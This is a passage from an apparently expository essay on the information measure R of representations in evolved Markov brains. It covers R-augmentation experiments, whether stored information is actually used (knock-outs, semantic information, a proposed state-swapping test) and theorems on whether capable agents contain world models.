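| Markov brains with probabilistic, mathematical, neural or NEAT gates | 10,000 | better at the end for all four types |
| Markov brains with mathematical gates | 40,000 | little effect |
| GP-Vector brains | 40,000 | clearly better |
| GP-Forests | 40,000 | almost no effect |
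| Recurrent neural networks | 10,000 | no effect |

Markov brains with mathematical gates were tested over both 10,000 and 40,000 generations. R-augmentation helped them in the shorter test but hardly at all in the longer one, as one would expect if it mainly speeds up evolution and ordinary selection catches up later.

In the 40,000-generation comparison that included the trees, rewarding R raised it in all three types of brain, even where performance did not improve. Without the reward, GP-Forests already had the highest R and GP-Vector brains had the lowest. Kirkpatrick concludes that rewarding R helps only brains that otherwise struggle to form representations. This fits the proposed mechanism, because selection does not need to protect the mutations that create useful stored information if such information is already common in a population.

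The recurrent networks are harder to explain. They made the correct decision less than 85 per cent of the time, so they had plenty of room to improve. According to Kirkpatrick, a fully connected network already carries information from every node to every other and may have "too much representation", so evolution has to remove connections rather than create memory. No experiment tested this directly. But Markov brains with neural gates, which also use weighted sums and tanh but are sparsely wired, benefited from rewarding R. This suggests that the recurrent networks' dense wiring makes the difference.

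### The search for a cause

To find out how R-augmentation works, Kirkpatrick evolved "Buffet Brains", which are Markov brains that can use all five gate types at once. The experiment had 500 replicates with R-augmentation and 500 without, each run for 10,000 generations. The augmented brains again performed better.

The five types of gate made up about the same proportions in both conditions, so rewarding R does not seem to lead evolution to choose gates better suited to memory. Augmented brains did have about half a gate more on average. Kirkpatrick suggests that the extra gates raised R without yet improving behaviour, and that later mutations could build on them. But they might equally never have become useful.

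Kirkpatrick also tested whether augmented brains have more loops, since a brain can keep information only by writing it back to its own nodes. Kirkpatrick counted the nodes that feed back into themselves and the pairs of nodes that feed each other. Each kind of loop made up about 8 per cent of all connections in both conditions. The count did not include longer loops or measure how well the brains used the loops they had.

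The two conditions differed more clearly in the mutations along the line of descent. For each step from parent to offspring, Kirkpatrick calculated the change in R and the change in performance, and treated them as a single movement on a map of R against performance. Most mutations changed neither. In ordinary lineages, the rest mainly changed performance alone. Augmented lineages had fewer movements, but these were larger and more often changed both quantities. Kirkpatrick concludes that the benefit comes from "evolutionary dynamics", the way mutation and selection change a population over generations, and not from a different kind of network.

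This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The line of descent contains only mutations that survived, so if selection rewards R, more of them will be mutations that change R, whether or not those changes help performance. In addition, under the proposed mechanism, R should rise first and performance later, when a second mutation uses the stored information. Mutations that change both at once do not show this sequence. Kirkpatrick acknowledges that the experiments could not confirm that R-augmentation saves useful mutations from drift.

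The recorded lineages would allow a more direct test. One could look for mutations that raised R but not performance, find the next large improvement in performance after each, and undo the mutation in the improved brain. If the improvement disappeared, it depended on information that the brain had stored before that information was useful. If this happened more often in augmented lineages than in ordinary ones, it would be good evidence for the mechanism.

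### Evolving with fewer trials

Calculating R takes computing time because a program must record and count the states of every brain in every generation. With the same number of trials, evolution always took longer with R-augmentation than without it.

Kirkpatrick tried to offset this by testing agents on fewer blocks. The whole population faced the same random selection of the 64 starting conditions, which changed every generation. The selections ranged from one condition to all 64, with 200 replicates of 10,000 generations for each size. At the end, the evolved brains faced all 64 conditions.

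| | Trials per generation | Final performance on all 64 trials | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-augmentation | 16 | 92.4% | about 1,800 seconds |
| Ordinary selection | 32 | 93.1% | about 2,370 seconds |

R-augmentation thus reached nearly the same performance with half as many trials and about a quarter less computing time. The time saving could be much greater in a task where the simulation is slow, such as one with realistic physics, because calculating R would take little time in comparison. Kirkpatrick did not test such a task.

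The explanation given for this result is that brains with better representations can fill in what they have not seen. But the formula also gives R more relative weight when there are fewer trials. The maximum R is worth 3.6 correct decisions however many trials there are, which is 23 per cent of 16 trials but only 6 per cent of 64. With four trials there are only five possible scores, so many agents tie, and R breaks the ties. R may therefore help partly because it is more finely graded than the trial score.

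A stricter test kept 16 of the 64 starting conditions out of evolution altogether and used them only at the end. The result depended on which 16 were missing:

| Starting conditions left out | Effect of R-augmentation on them |
|---|---|
| 16 chosen at random | better, mainly with fewer than 20 trials per generation |
| Four neighbouring starting columns | better, often by 5 percentage points or more with fewer than 18 trials |
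| Four evenly spaced starting columns | no notable difference |
| One combination of size and direction | no notable difference, and very low performance in both |

In the last case, both kinds of brain were right well under half the time. They could do worse than guessing because the test included blocks that evolution had left out. If small blocks never move left during evolution, for example, every block moving left is large, and a brain can handle these blocks perfectly by avoiding them all. When the test includes a small block moving left, the brain wrongly avoids it. A brain that decided by size alone would not make this mistake. Rewarding R did not lead evolution to prefer such brains, even though it rewarded brains for representing size.

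### How much R does a good brain have?

R-augmentation assumes that more R is better. Kirkpatrick used MAP-Elites to find out how R, smearedness and performance are related. This search algorithm keeps a varied collection of solutions instead of a single competing population.

The algorithm used a grid with R on one axis, in steps of 0.2 bits from 0 to 2, and smearedness on the other, in steps of 0.9 from 0 to 18. Brains outside these ranges went into extra cells at the edges. Each cell held only the best-performing brain found so far with that combination of values, so a brain with low R never had to compete with one with high R. The search began with 100 random brains. At every update, it picked ten brains from the grid, mutated them, and measured the performance, R and smearedness of the results. A new brain entered its cell if the cell was empty or if the brain outperformed the one already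 there.

Each of the 100 replicates ran for 200,000 updates. That makes 2 million tested brains, the same number as in 20,000 generations of an ordinary population of 100. Kirkpatrick then averaged the performance in each cell over the replicates.

| | Block catching | Number comparison |
|---|---|---|
| R in the best cell | 0.8 to 1.0 bits | 1.0 to 1.2 bits |
| Smearedness in the best cell | 3.6 to 4.5 | 2.7 to 3.6 |
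| Average performance in the best cell | 99.7% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary selection, for comparison | 97.4% | 97.4% |

In block catching, the best brains had an R of less than a third of the 3 bits that the formula treats as the maximum. A good brain's R stays low partly because R is averaged over the block's whole fall, and partly because an agent can discard information it no longer needs. An agent also needs to remember less if it keeps useful information where its sensors can detect it.

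The peak gives little support to the idea that too much R harms a brain. If a perfect brain with 0.9 bits used spare hidden nodes to store old sensor readings that no other gate uses, its R would normally rise while its moves stayed the same. So perfect brains with higher R should exist, at least as long as there are spare nodes. The lower performance in the high-R cells more likely means that good brains there were harder for the search to find.

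The peak shows that excellent performance in block catching takes only about 1 bit of R, but the formula keeps rewarding R beyond that point. For a brain with 0.9 bits, another bit would raise fitness by 26 per cent, while another correct decision would raise it by 21 per cent. R-augmentation probably works because most evolving brains are still below the peak, where more stored information is likely to be useful. Once they reach it, the same reward could make selection favour higher R over correcting the last few wrong decisions. Evolving brains with a bonus that stops growing at 1 bit would test whether this happens.

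Kirkpatrick tried a related idea with smearedness, using a bonus that was largest at a chosen target value. In block catching, targets of 4, 6 and 10 gave better final performance than ordinary selection, but 2 and 8 did not. There is no obvious reason why 8 should be worse than both 6 and 10, so some of these differences may be due to chance. In number comparison, no target did better than R-augmentation. Kirkpatrick points out that nobody knows the best target for a new task in advance, and that finding it can take more computing time than it saves.

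The map for number comparison deserves less confidence. Its best cell averaged 86.7 per cent, far below what ordinary selection achieved with the same number of tested brains. The peak at 1.0 to 1.2 bits therefore comes from a search that had not found good brains, which may have a different R. In block catching, by contrast, MAP-Elites did significantly better than R-augmentation. Kirkpatrick suspects that the smearedness axis was too wide for number comparison, where many cells with high values stayed empty.

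### The experimenter's part

R-augmentation works only if the experimenter knows which features of the environment matter. Kirkpatrick gives the example of blocks in two colours, where colour has nothing to do with which blocks to catch. Rewarding knowledge of colour would probably not help, but a bit about colour would earn the same bonus as a bit about direction.

The choice of features also complicates the comparison with ordinary selection. Under ordinary selection, fitness depends only on whether the agent ends up in the right place, while under R-augmentation it also depends on how well the brain's internal states match the block's true size, direction and side at every step. The experimenter has in effect specified which three facts are worth remembering. Some of the improvement must come from this added information, which is available only when someone already understands the task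 and can read the true state of the environment, as in a simulation.

Rewarding R for an irrelevant feature such as colour would help separate these effects. If brains still improved, the benefit would come from evolving memory of any kind, which later mutations could adapt to other uses. Otherwise, the benefit would come from the experimenter's knowledge of the task.

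## Does a high R show that the agent uses what it knows?

R-augmentation rewards an agent for information in its hidden nodes even if no gate passes that information to a motor. Schossau and colleagues acknowledged this when they proposed the method, writing that an agent might represent an incoming threat and fail to respond, and that another might reach high fitness on sensor input alone, without any representations. The difference between R and performance was an advantage for their purpose, because if R simply tracked performance, rewarding it would amount to rewarding performance twice.

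Marstaller and colleagues, by contrast, had used the link between R and performance to argue that R reflects what representations are for. They also concluded that identifying which nodes represent which features helps to separate information that is merely present from information "specifically used as a representation". But finding information about the block's direction in a node does not show that any gate reads it. The formula for R includes only the environment, the sensors and the internal states, not what the agent does next.

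### A memory that nothing reads

Suppose a block-catching brain has only two gates, each with four inputs and four outputs. One copies the four sensors into four hidden nodes, and the other copies those nodes into four more. The hidden nodes always hold the last two sensor readings. No gate writes to a motor, so the agent never moves. It makes the correct decision in 45 per cent of trials, as does any agent whose sensors don't affect its motors.

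We can calculate this agent's R exactly, because over 20 steps a block passes through all 20 columns relative to an agent that stands still. The sensors leave 2.50 bits of uncertainty about the block's side, size and direction. The two stored readings reduce this to 1.79 bits, so R is about 0.72 bits. This is similar to the average for Markov brains after 10,000 generations of evolution, which stayed below 0.8. With enough hidden nodes to keep every reading since the start of the trial, the motionless agent would have an R of 1.83 bits. The best brains in Kirkpatrick's MAP-Elites search, which used a slightly different version of the task, had R values between 0.8 and 1.0.

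The example follows from a general fact about deterministic brains. If every trial starts from the same internal state, the state at any later moment depends only on the sensor readings up to then. It cannot contain more information about the block than those readings did:

$$R_t = I(E_t:M_t|S_t) \;\le\; I(E_t:S_0,\dots,S_{t-1}|S_t)$$

The two sides are equal if every history of readings leaves the brain in a different state, because an observer could then work out the history from the state. Shuffling which state goes with which history would not change R, since mutual information does not depend on how one variable encodes another. A brain with such a scrambled record has the highest R that its sensors and movements allow, even if no gate uses any of it to control movement. A brain that works out the block's direction, forgets everything else and catches every small block will usually have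 a lower R.

### What selection keeps

Evolution would probably not preserve two idle gates of this kind. The gene for a gate with four inputs and four outputs contains 256 table entries, and at the usual mutation rate about three in four copies of the gene have at least one change. Selection removes harmful changes only if the gate affects fitness. So if a memory has lasted for thousands of generations in a lineage selected for performance alone, it has probably been useful for something.

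This reply resembles teleosemantics, a philosophical theory of meaning. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) summarise the theory in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. It holds that a trait carries meaning if selection favoured it because it correlated with some state of the world. For example, a frog snaps at small black spots because the ones its ancestors encountered tended to be flies. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that the theory applies only to things that have evolved, and that it makes meaning depend on the past. Neither objection is a problem for Markov brains, because they have evolved and their line of descent contains every mutation that led to them.

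An experiment on learning found a similar effect. *From Prediction to Self* (2026) trained small recurrent networks to predict their input, while an extra training signal forced them to encode whether they were currently acting. In one group, a network's actions affected its input. In the control group, the actions had the same statistics but no effect on the input. Both groups learned the encoding almost perfectly. When the extra signal stopped, the encoding persisted in the first group, where it helped with prediction, and decayed in the control group.

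But selection acts on gates, and one gate can store several kinds of information. A stored sensor reading that a brain needs for working out direction also carries information about the block's size and side. All of this counts towards R, even though some of it may never affect a move. The reply also fails for brains evolved with R-augmentation, because there a memory can survive only because it raises R. When Schossau and colleagues selected for R alone, they suggested that the resulting representations "might not be used to improve performance".

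As Markov brains evolve, their movements depend less on the current sensor reading, but this shows only that something inside the brain drives the motors. The published rules of one perfect brain are better evidence that the agent uses what it knows, because under them a stored trace of a block can move the agent when all its sensors read zero.

For brains without such a convenient rule, one could calculate how much of R shows up in the next move:

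$$I(E_t:A_{t+1}|S_t) \;\le\; I(E_t:M_t|S_t) = R_t$$

A stands for the two motor nodes, as before. The inequality holds because the sensor reading and the internal state together determine the next move of a deterministic brain. For the motionless agent, the left side is zero. Marstaller and colleagues recorded everything needed for this calculation, but they report only the information the sensors share with the motors. A low value would not prove that the rest of R is unused, since a brain may store something now and act on it five steps later.

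### Knocking out nodes

Disturbing the brain is a more direct way to find out what it uses. Edlund and colleagues knocked out each node of their maze-running Markov brains in four ways. They fixed the value that gates read from the node at 0 or at 1, and they fixed the value written to it at 0 or at 1. Some evolved brains rely on a node because it never changes, for example to keep selecting the same rows of a gate's table. A node is probably such a constant if only one of the two read knock-outs lowers performance, and it stores or processes information if both do.

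Knock-outs would show that the motionless agent doesn't use the information in its hidden nodes, since fixing any of them would not change its behavior. They are harder to interpret in a working brain, because a single node may carry some information about size, direction and the agent's last move, and a knock-out removes all of it together. A drop in performance therefore shows that the agent needs the node, but not that it uses the node's information about the block.

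R's proponents have since compared an information measure with knock-outs, though in a different kind of network. In *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, Hintze and Adami (2023) trained networks with 20 hidden nodes to recognise handwritten digits. They measured "relay information", the amount of information about the digit that passes through a given set of hidden nodes to the output. Unlike R, this measure includes the output. As a control, they combined ten networks, each with two hidden nodes and trained to recognise one digit, so they knew in advance which nodes recognised which digit.

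Hintze and Adami then knocked out sets of nodes by setting their values to zero. Relay information accounted for at least 75 per cent of the variance in the damage in the combined network, and at least 45 per cent in the ordinary one. The ordinary network spread its information more widely, and many of its relay nodes were not individually essential because other nodes carried the same information. They also warn of the opposite error, in which noise in a node with no function accidentally disturbs the output.

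These results support the idea that information and its use are often correlated when the measure of information includes the output. They do not test R, because the networks have no memory and compute each answer from the picture in a single pass.

The size of the damage also depends on how one disturbs the brain. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) tested evolved agents by changing the connection weights in the interior of their networks. Setting these weights to zero reduced the agents' fitness by 18 to 23 per cent, while shuffling them at random reduced it by 46 to 55 per cent. Wrong signals from the interior apparently did more harm than no signals. According to the paper, the agents relied on their interiors, but a simpler reflex might still have solved the task.

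### Acting on information and failing

An agent can also act on everything it knows and still do badly. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) gives a simple example. A fair coin sets a challenge of 0 or 1. In the first controller, a sensor registers the challenge, an internal channel passes it on, and an actuator produces a response, which is correct if it equals the challenge. The sensor and the actuator each make errors 10 per cent of the time, and the internal channel 5 per cent. A second controller is identical except that it reverses every action.

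| | First controller | Reversing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Information through the sensor | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Information through the internal channel | 0.71 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Information through the actuator | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Correct responses | 78.8% | 21.2% |

Both controllers use their information in the sense that it determines what they do, but only the first uses it to do the task. No measure built from these three quantities can distinguish them, because reversing a signal does not change its mutual information.

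LuValle and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. If a controller in this task has an error rate ε below one half, each of the three links must carry at least

$$1 - h(\varepsilon) \text{ bits}$$

where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. For the first controller, with an error rate of 21.2 per cent, this minimum is 0.25 bits. The proof assumes that the agent cannot predict the challenge, that different challenges need different responses, and that no signal can reach the response by another route.

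Good performance can be evidence that an agent uses what it knows, where a high R is not. If an agent catches blocks better than any memoryless agent with the same body could, it must be using some memory. The comparison with memoryless agents matters because Van Dartel's reactive agents could use their position relative to the block instead of memory. Performance also doesn't show which bits the agent uses, which R was meant to help identify.

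### Two animats and the observer's choice

Albantakis (2017), in *A Tale of Two Animats*, objects to R on further grounds. The essay is about what a system needs to have goals. Its examples are animats (simulated animals) from the easiest of the four block-catching tasks that Albantakis and colleagues studied in 2014. Some of the 13 perfect brains from that task had only two hidden nodes.

The essay compares two of the perfect brains. In one, signals run only forwards, from the sensors through the hidden nodes to the motors. In the other, the two hidden nodes also feed back into each other. A feedforward brain can still have a short memory, because a signal takes one update to pass through each gate, as in the two copying gates described above.

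Albantakis did not calculate R for these animats. Their two hidden nodes and two motor nodes can hold at most 4 bits, which is enough in principle for four two-valued features. But the larger brains of the 2013 paper, with ten hidden nodes, reached an R of only about 0.6 bits. Albantakis concludes that animats do not seem to need much information about such features beyond what their sensors show.

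This conclusion is doubtful, because the 0.6 bits is an average that includes unsuccessful replicates and the early steps of each fall. A better test would measure R in the 13 perfect brains at the step when each commits to a move.

The essay's criticism of R does not depend on this number. Albantakis points out that R does not capture whether a representation plays any causal role in behaviour. The same is true of decoding, a brain-imaging method in which a classifier learns to predict what a person is seeing from their brain activity. Successful decoding shows that brain activity contains information the classifier can use, but the brain itself may not use it.

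Albantakis also calls the information that R measures "extrinsic". An observer has to choose which features of the world to include in E, and has to see both the block and the brain to find the correlation between them. The result means something to the observer, whether or not it means anything to the animat. Schossau and colleagues accept the premise, writing that R "cannot be measured intrinsically".

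Albantakis looks instead at how the parts of a brain constrain one another. An AND gate with two inputs is on only if both inputs were on, so being on rules out three of the four possible input pairs, while being off rules out only one. Measuring such constraints involves putting the system into all its possible states with equal probability and seeing what follows from each. This separates causal links from correlations that merely occur during the system's normal operation. Together, the constraints form the system's "cause-effect structure", and Albantakis argues that a goal can matter to a system only if it is part of this structure.

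According to integrated information theory, the structure must also belong to a single whole, in which every part affects the rest and is affected by it. The feedforward brain has no such whole. Its Φ is zero, and Albantakis calls it "a cascade of switches". In the other brain, the two hidden nodes form a tiny whole with at most three mechanisms, one for each node and one for the pair. These could at best express something like "same" or "different". That is still far from a goal, and Albantakis leaves open what kind of structure would be enough.

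One can accept that R leaves out causation without accepting integrated information theory. The further claim that only an integrated system can have goals of its own depends on the theory, and the two animats cannot test it because both perform perfectly. Whether a brain is integrated also does not determine whether it uses its information. If cutting a wire in the feedforward brain ruins its performance, the brain was using the information that wire carried, even though its Φ is zero.

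There is also a good case for measuring from outside, because what a brain knows about a block is a relation between the two and can't be measured by looking at the brain alone. Haugeland thought it must be possible for a representation to be wrong, and to tell that it is wrong, someone has to check it against the world. The choice of features isn't arbitrary in this task either, since the block's size determines whether the agent should catch it, and its side and direction determine where the agent should go. Two experimenters who use the same features and the same recordings will get the same R.

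If a brain relies on a feature of the environment that the experimenter left out, such as the exact distance to the block, R may miss it. A low R is therefore weak evidence that a brain knows little.

### Semantic information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure takes into account whether a system uses its information. They define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that the system needs to continue existing. To find it, they scramble the correlation between system and environment and see whether this affects how long the system lasts. Swapping rocks between fields makes no difference to how long the rocks last. But if birds that have hidden food are moved to a different forest, more of them starve, so their memory of where the food is contains semantic information.

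The calculation requires a "viability function", which measures how well the system is maintaining itself after a chosen time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative of the entropy of the system's state, because a living thing can stay alive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of its matter. They then consider partial scrambles, each of which groups some states of the environment together so that the system can no longer distinguish between them. The amount of semantic information is the least information that a scramble can leave without changing viability.

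In one of their examples, a system has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, but only the bit indicating which of two places contains food affects its survival. Scrambling could remove the other 1,000 bits without affecting survival.

They also simulated an agent that starts in the middle of five locations in a row. Food is in one of the five, with equal probability, and the agent knows which, so it has log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, of information about the food's location. In each step the agent moves towards the food, and it can eat if the food is at most one location away. It can eat immediately if the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, so it only needs to distinguish "far left", "near" and "far right". These have probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.37 bits. About 59 per cent of the agent's information is therefore semantic.

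In a variation, the agent moves away from the food. Its information then has negative value, because scrambling it would help the agent survive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert still count such bits as semantic, because they affect survival, and measure their value separately.

| | R | Stored semantic information |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | information in internal states beyond the current sensor reading | the part of a system's information about its environment that affects viability |
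| Method | records the agent's normal behaviour | scrambles the information and compares what follows |
| What the scientist chooses | features of the environment | viability function, timescale, and boundary between system and environment |
| Information that changes nothing | counts | does not count |

Semantic information still depends partly on the scientist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the person analysing the system chooses the viability function. They argue that this choice is less arbitrary than choosing a goal, because a system usually has to survive to achieve any goal. This defence is weak for a block-catching agent, because the agent does not die when it misses a block and an experimenter decided what counts as a correct decision.

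Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the method to a simulated forager. They knew of only one earlier application, to synthetic cells. Their forager detects food within a distance D, heads straight for it, and collects it when it comes within a smaller distance r. They added noise to the forager's sense of direction, so its heading could be off by up to a fraction η of a half-turn either way, and ran the simulation 10,000 times at each of 200 noise levels.

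Small errors hardly affected how long the forager lived. Its lifetime fell sharply only above the noise level at which it began to miss food altogether:

$$\eta_c = \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{r}{D}$$

If r is half of D, the forager can be wrong by 30 degrees either way and still collect everything it detects. Each detection then needs to supply only log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, about the direction of the food. More precision would barely help the forager. But Sowinski and colleagues scrambled what the sensor delivers, not what the agent remembers, so their experiment tests a different kind of information from the kind R measures.

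### A scrambling test for R

An equivalent test for R would scramble the agent's memory and leave its sensors alone. For a Markov brain it could go as follows.

1. Record the brain and the block in all trials, as for calculating R.
2. Stop a trial at some step and list all the trials in which the sensors showed the same reading at that step.
3. Pick one of these trials at random and copy the brain's internal state from it into the stopped trial.
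4. Let the trial continue, and see whether the agent still makes the correct decision.
5. Repeat this for every trial and every step, and compare the average with the agent's normal performance.

At the step where the swap happens, the internal state gives no information about the block beyond what the sensors show, so R is zero. Unlike a knock-out, the swap always puts the brain into a state it enters in normal life. A swap early in the fall may do little harm, because the agent has time to observe the block again. Swapping at different steps would show when the brain depends on its memory.

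To scramble a single feature, one would choose only among trials in which the other features match. If the block has the same size and is on the same side in both trials, for instance, the swap affects only what the brain knows about direction. Partial scrambles like those of Kolchinsky and Wolpert are possible too. Three two-valued features have eight combinations, and there are 4,140 ways to sort eight things into groups, so a computer could try them all. Write φ(E) for the group that the block's features fall into. If each swap picks only trials with the same sensor reading and the same group, the used part of R is

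$$R_{\text{used}} = \min_{\varphi}\, I(\varphi(E):M|S) \quad \text{with performance unchanged}$$

This cannot exceed R. It is zero for the motionless agent, because no swap affects what the agent does. Scrambling would improve the performance of an agent that reliably catches the wrong blocks.

*Causal Leverage Density* (Bartlett 2024) adapts the method to systems such as neural networks, which do not have to keep themselves alive, by measuring how much a scramble changes the system's future path instead of its viability. Applied to a Markov brain, this would show whether information affects the agent's movements at all, while comparing performance after the swap would show whether the information helps the agent.

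The swap can also test whether the experimenter's choice of features left out something important. Suppose the experimenter swaps states only between trials in which the sensor reading and all three features match. If performance still falls, the brain relies on something else, such as the agent's own last move or the exact position of the block.

No published experiment seems to have applied such a test to R. The closest recent parallel involves agents that keep their memories in written files. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), 13 agents spent 30 hours in a world of blocks and wrote down what they learned. One of their goals was to build as many towers as possible. The world started with enough blocks for only two towers, but nearly all the agents discovered that throwing a rock hard enough made more blocks. The experimenters erased every mention of this technique from one agent's files.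 Its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on three other goals did not change. General damage to its memory would probably have lowered those scores too, so the agent must have been using what it knew about making blocks.

The experimenters could do this because they could find every mention of the technique by reading the files. In a Markov brain, information about direction may exist only as the XOR of two nodes, and the experimenter may not know which two. Swapping whole internal states avoids this problem, because the experimenter needs to know only which trials to swap between.

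## Is what R measures a model of the world?

Marstaller and colleagues begin the abstract of their 2013 paper by calling representations "internal models of the environment". The word "model" can refer to at least three different things that an agent might have:

- **Knowledge of state** is knowing how things out of sight stand at the moment. An agent has it if it knows which side the block is on while all its sensors read zero.
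- **Knowledge of dynamics** is knowing how the world changes, both by itself and in response to the agent's moves. An example is knowing that blocks keep sliding in the same direction.
- **Planning** is using knowledge of dynamics to compare possible moves before making one.

Engineers treat state estimation, system identification (working out unknown dynamics from data) and control as separate problems, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) does. R measures only knowledge of the environment's state.

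### An agent that sees everything

R cannot exceed H(E|S), the uncertainty about the environment E that remains once the sensor states S are known. If the sensors reveal everything in E, this limit is zero. For example, if a chess program receives the full position before every move and E is that position, its R is zero whether it looks twenty moves ahead or plays at random.

In the block-catching task, R could be above zero even if the sensors covered the whole grid, because a single picture does not show which way the block is sliding. If another sensor detected direction, R would be zero for side, size and direction in every brain, though a brain might still predict the block's whole path correctly.

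An agent can also have a high R without any knowledge of dynamics. The motionless agent that stores its last two sensor readings has an R of 0.72 bits, but nothing in its brain compares the two readings. If the stored readings are 1000 and then 1100, the block is sliding to the right, but only the experimenter's table of frequencies links these readings to that direction. The experimenter built the table by recording how blocks move, so it contains the knowledge of dynamics that the brain lacks.

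### A forward version of R

Marstaller and colleagues also paired the present internal states with earlier states of the environment. One can pair them with later states in the same way:

$$R_{t+k} = I(E_{t+k}:M_t\,|\,S_t)$$

This forward version measures how much information the internal states carry about the environment k steps from now, beyond what the current sensor reading provides. The papers on R do not seem to report it.

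Suppose a lamp flashes on every fourth step, and the agent's one sensor shows whether it is on. If E is whether the lamp is on, R is zero. Suppose the brain also has two hidden nodes that count the steps since the last flash. When the sensor is off, which is three quarters of the time, the lamp comes on at the next step in one case out of three. The counter removes all 0.92 bits of that uncertainty, so the forward version of R for one step ahead is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bits.

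So the forward version can capture useful knowledge that R misses. In the block-catching task, it would count a brain's knowledge of the exact distance to the block. Distance is not one of the experimenter's features, but together with direction it determines when the block will pass to the agent's other side.

However, the forward version does not show that the brain itself predicts anything. It is also 0.69 bits for a brain that replaces the counter with two nodes storing the last two sensor readings, because these readings also reveal whether the lamp is about to flash. If someone covers the sensor, the counter stays in step with the lamp, but the stored readings soon both become zero.

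An experimenter could run a similar test on evolved brains by switching off the sensors partway through a trial and measuring R some steps later. The block's size and direction would not be informative, because they stay the same and a brain only has to store them. Which side of the agent the block is on changes as they move, so a brain without sensors has to update that information. The experimenter would need to pool several delays, because at a single fixed delay the frequency table could link a brain's stored last sight of the block to the block's current side, even if the brain had updated nothing.

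A second problem is that an agent's internal states help to determine its future. A hidden node that only makes the agent alternate between left and right, for example, is unrelated to the block, but it helps predict which side the block will be on next, because the agent's move affects that. For one step ahead, one can correct for this by also conditioning on the agent's next move:

$$I(E_{t+1}:M_t\,|\,S_t,A_{t+1})$$

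The corrected forward version of R is always zero if the sensors show the full state of the world. The next state then depends only on the present state, the agent's move and perhaps chance, so the brain's state gives no further information about it. The corrected version therefore still measures knowledge of the world's state, but only the part that affects the next step.

The difficulty is that the dynamics are the same in every trial, so they have no entropy. But the line between state and dynamics depends partly on the description. The block's direction is both a fact about its present state and a rule for how its position will change. One could describe the task as two worlds, one where blocks slide left and one where they slide right. R for direction would then measure whether the brain knows which world it is in. So R can measure knowledge of dynamics to the extent that the experimenter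 varies them and includes them in E.

No version of R that relies on a record of actual events can measure planning. An agent that plans might consider staying under a large block, foresee the collision and move away. The collision never happens, so nothing in the record corresponds to the internal states that represent it. Marstaller and colleagues accept this limit, writing that information about imagined worlds would not count towards R. Conversely, the motionless agent never chooses a move, but its forward R is positive because its stored readings carry information about where the block is going.

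### Must a good regulator be a model?

One can also ask whether an agent that performs well must contain a model, whatever its internal states look like. The best-known argument that it must is the good regulator theorem, which the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. They concluded that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature.

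Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem shows only that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy. A policy is the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Conant and Ashby interpret this rule as a model because it assigns an action to each state. But the rule may assign the same action to every state, so by that standard the motionless agent is a model of its block.

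Minimising entropy is also different from succeeding at a task. An agent that decides wrongly in all 80 trials has outcomes as predictable as a perfect agent's. So even if a block-catching brain met the theorem's assumptions, we would learn little from the conclusion about what the brain knows.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about knowledge of dynamics. They define a world model as an approximation of the probabilities P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and distinguish this from a representation of the present state.

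The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. The agent is given a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's policy is deterministic, and for every goal its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

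Under these assumptions, an experimenter can estimate the probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching its choices. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with probability 0.35. The experimenter tells the robot that it succeeds if it begins with action a and the door then opens on at most k of its next 20 pushes, or if it begins with action b and the door then opens on more than k of them. A perfect agent begins with b for every k up to 6 and with a from 7 onwards, because those choices are more likely to succeed. The experimenter can infer from this switch that the probability is close to 6 or 7 in 20.

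The error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where P is the true probability. For a perfect agent and a transition with a probability of one half, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent can handle sequences of 51 subgoals, and at most 0.01 if it can handle 5,001. The proof needs only a small set of these either-or goals.

Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

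The result does not extend to agents that pursue goals only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind may make choices that reveal nothing about the probabilities. They also note that their theorem shows that an agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

This theorem applies only where the agent sees the full state, so R for that state is zero in every case it covers. In these cases, very capable agents must contain a detailed model of dynamics that R cannot detect. R may be more useful where the agent sees only part of its world, because R measures knowledge of hidden variables. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables in that setting.

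### When the agent sees only part of the world

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and whose choices may be random. The failure rate δ must now be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between a and b would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices would carry no information about the environment.

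Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. For deterministic agents that see the full state, an experimenter can recover the probabilities from choices between just two sequences, with an error that shrinks roughly as (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

Cifuentes points out that the extension to partial observation holds even if all states look the same to the agent. The goals have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually reach every state it needs to visit. It needs to know the relevant probability only for its first move, when it chooses between a and b, and it may then achieve its goal without noticing.

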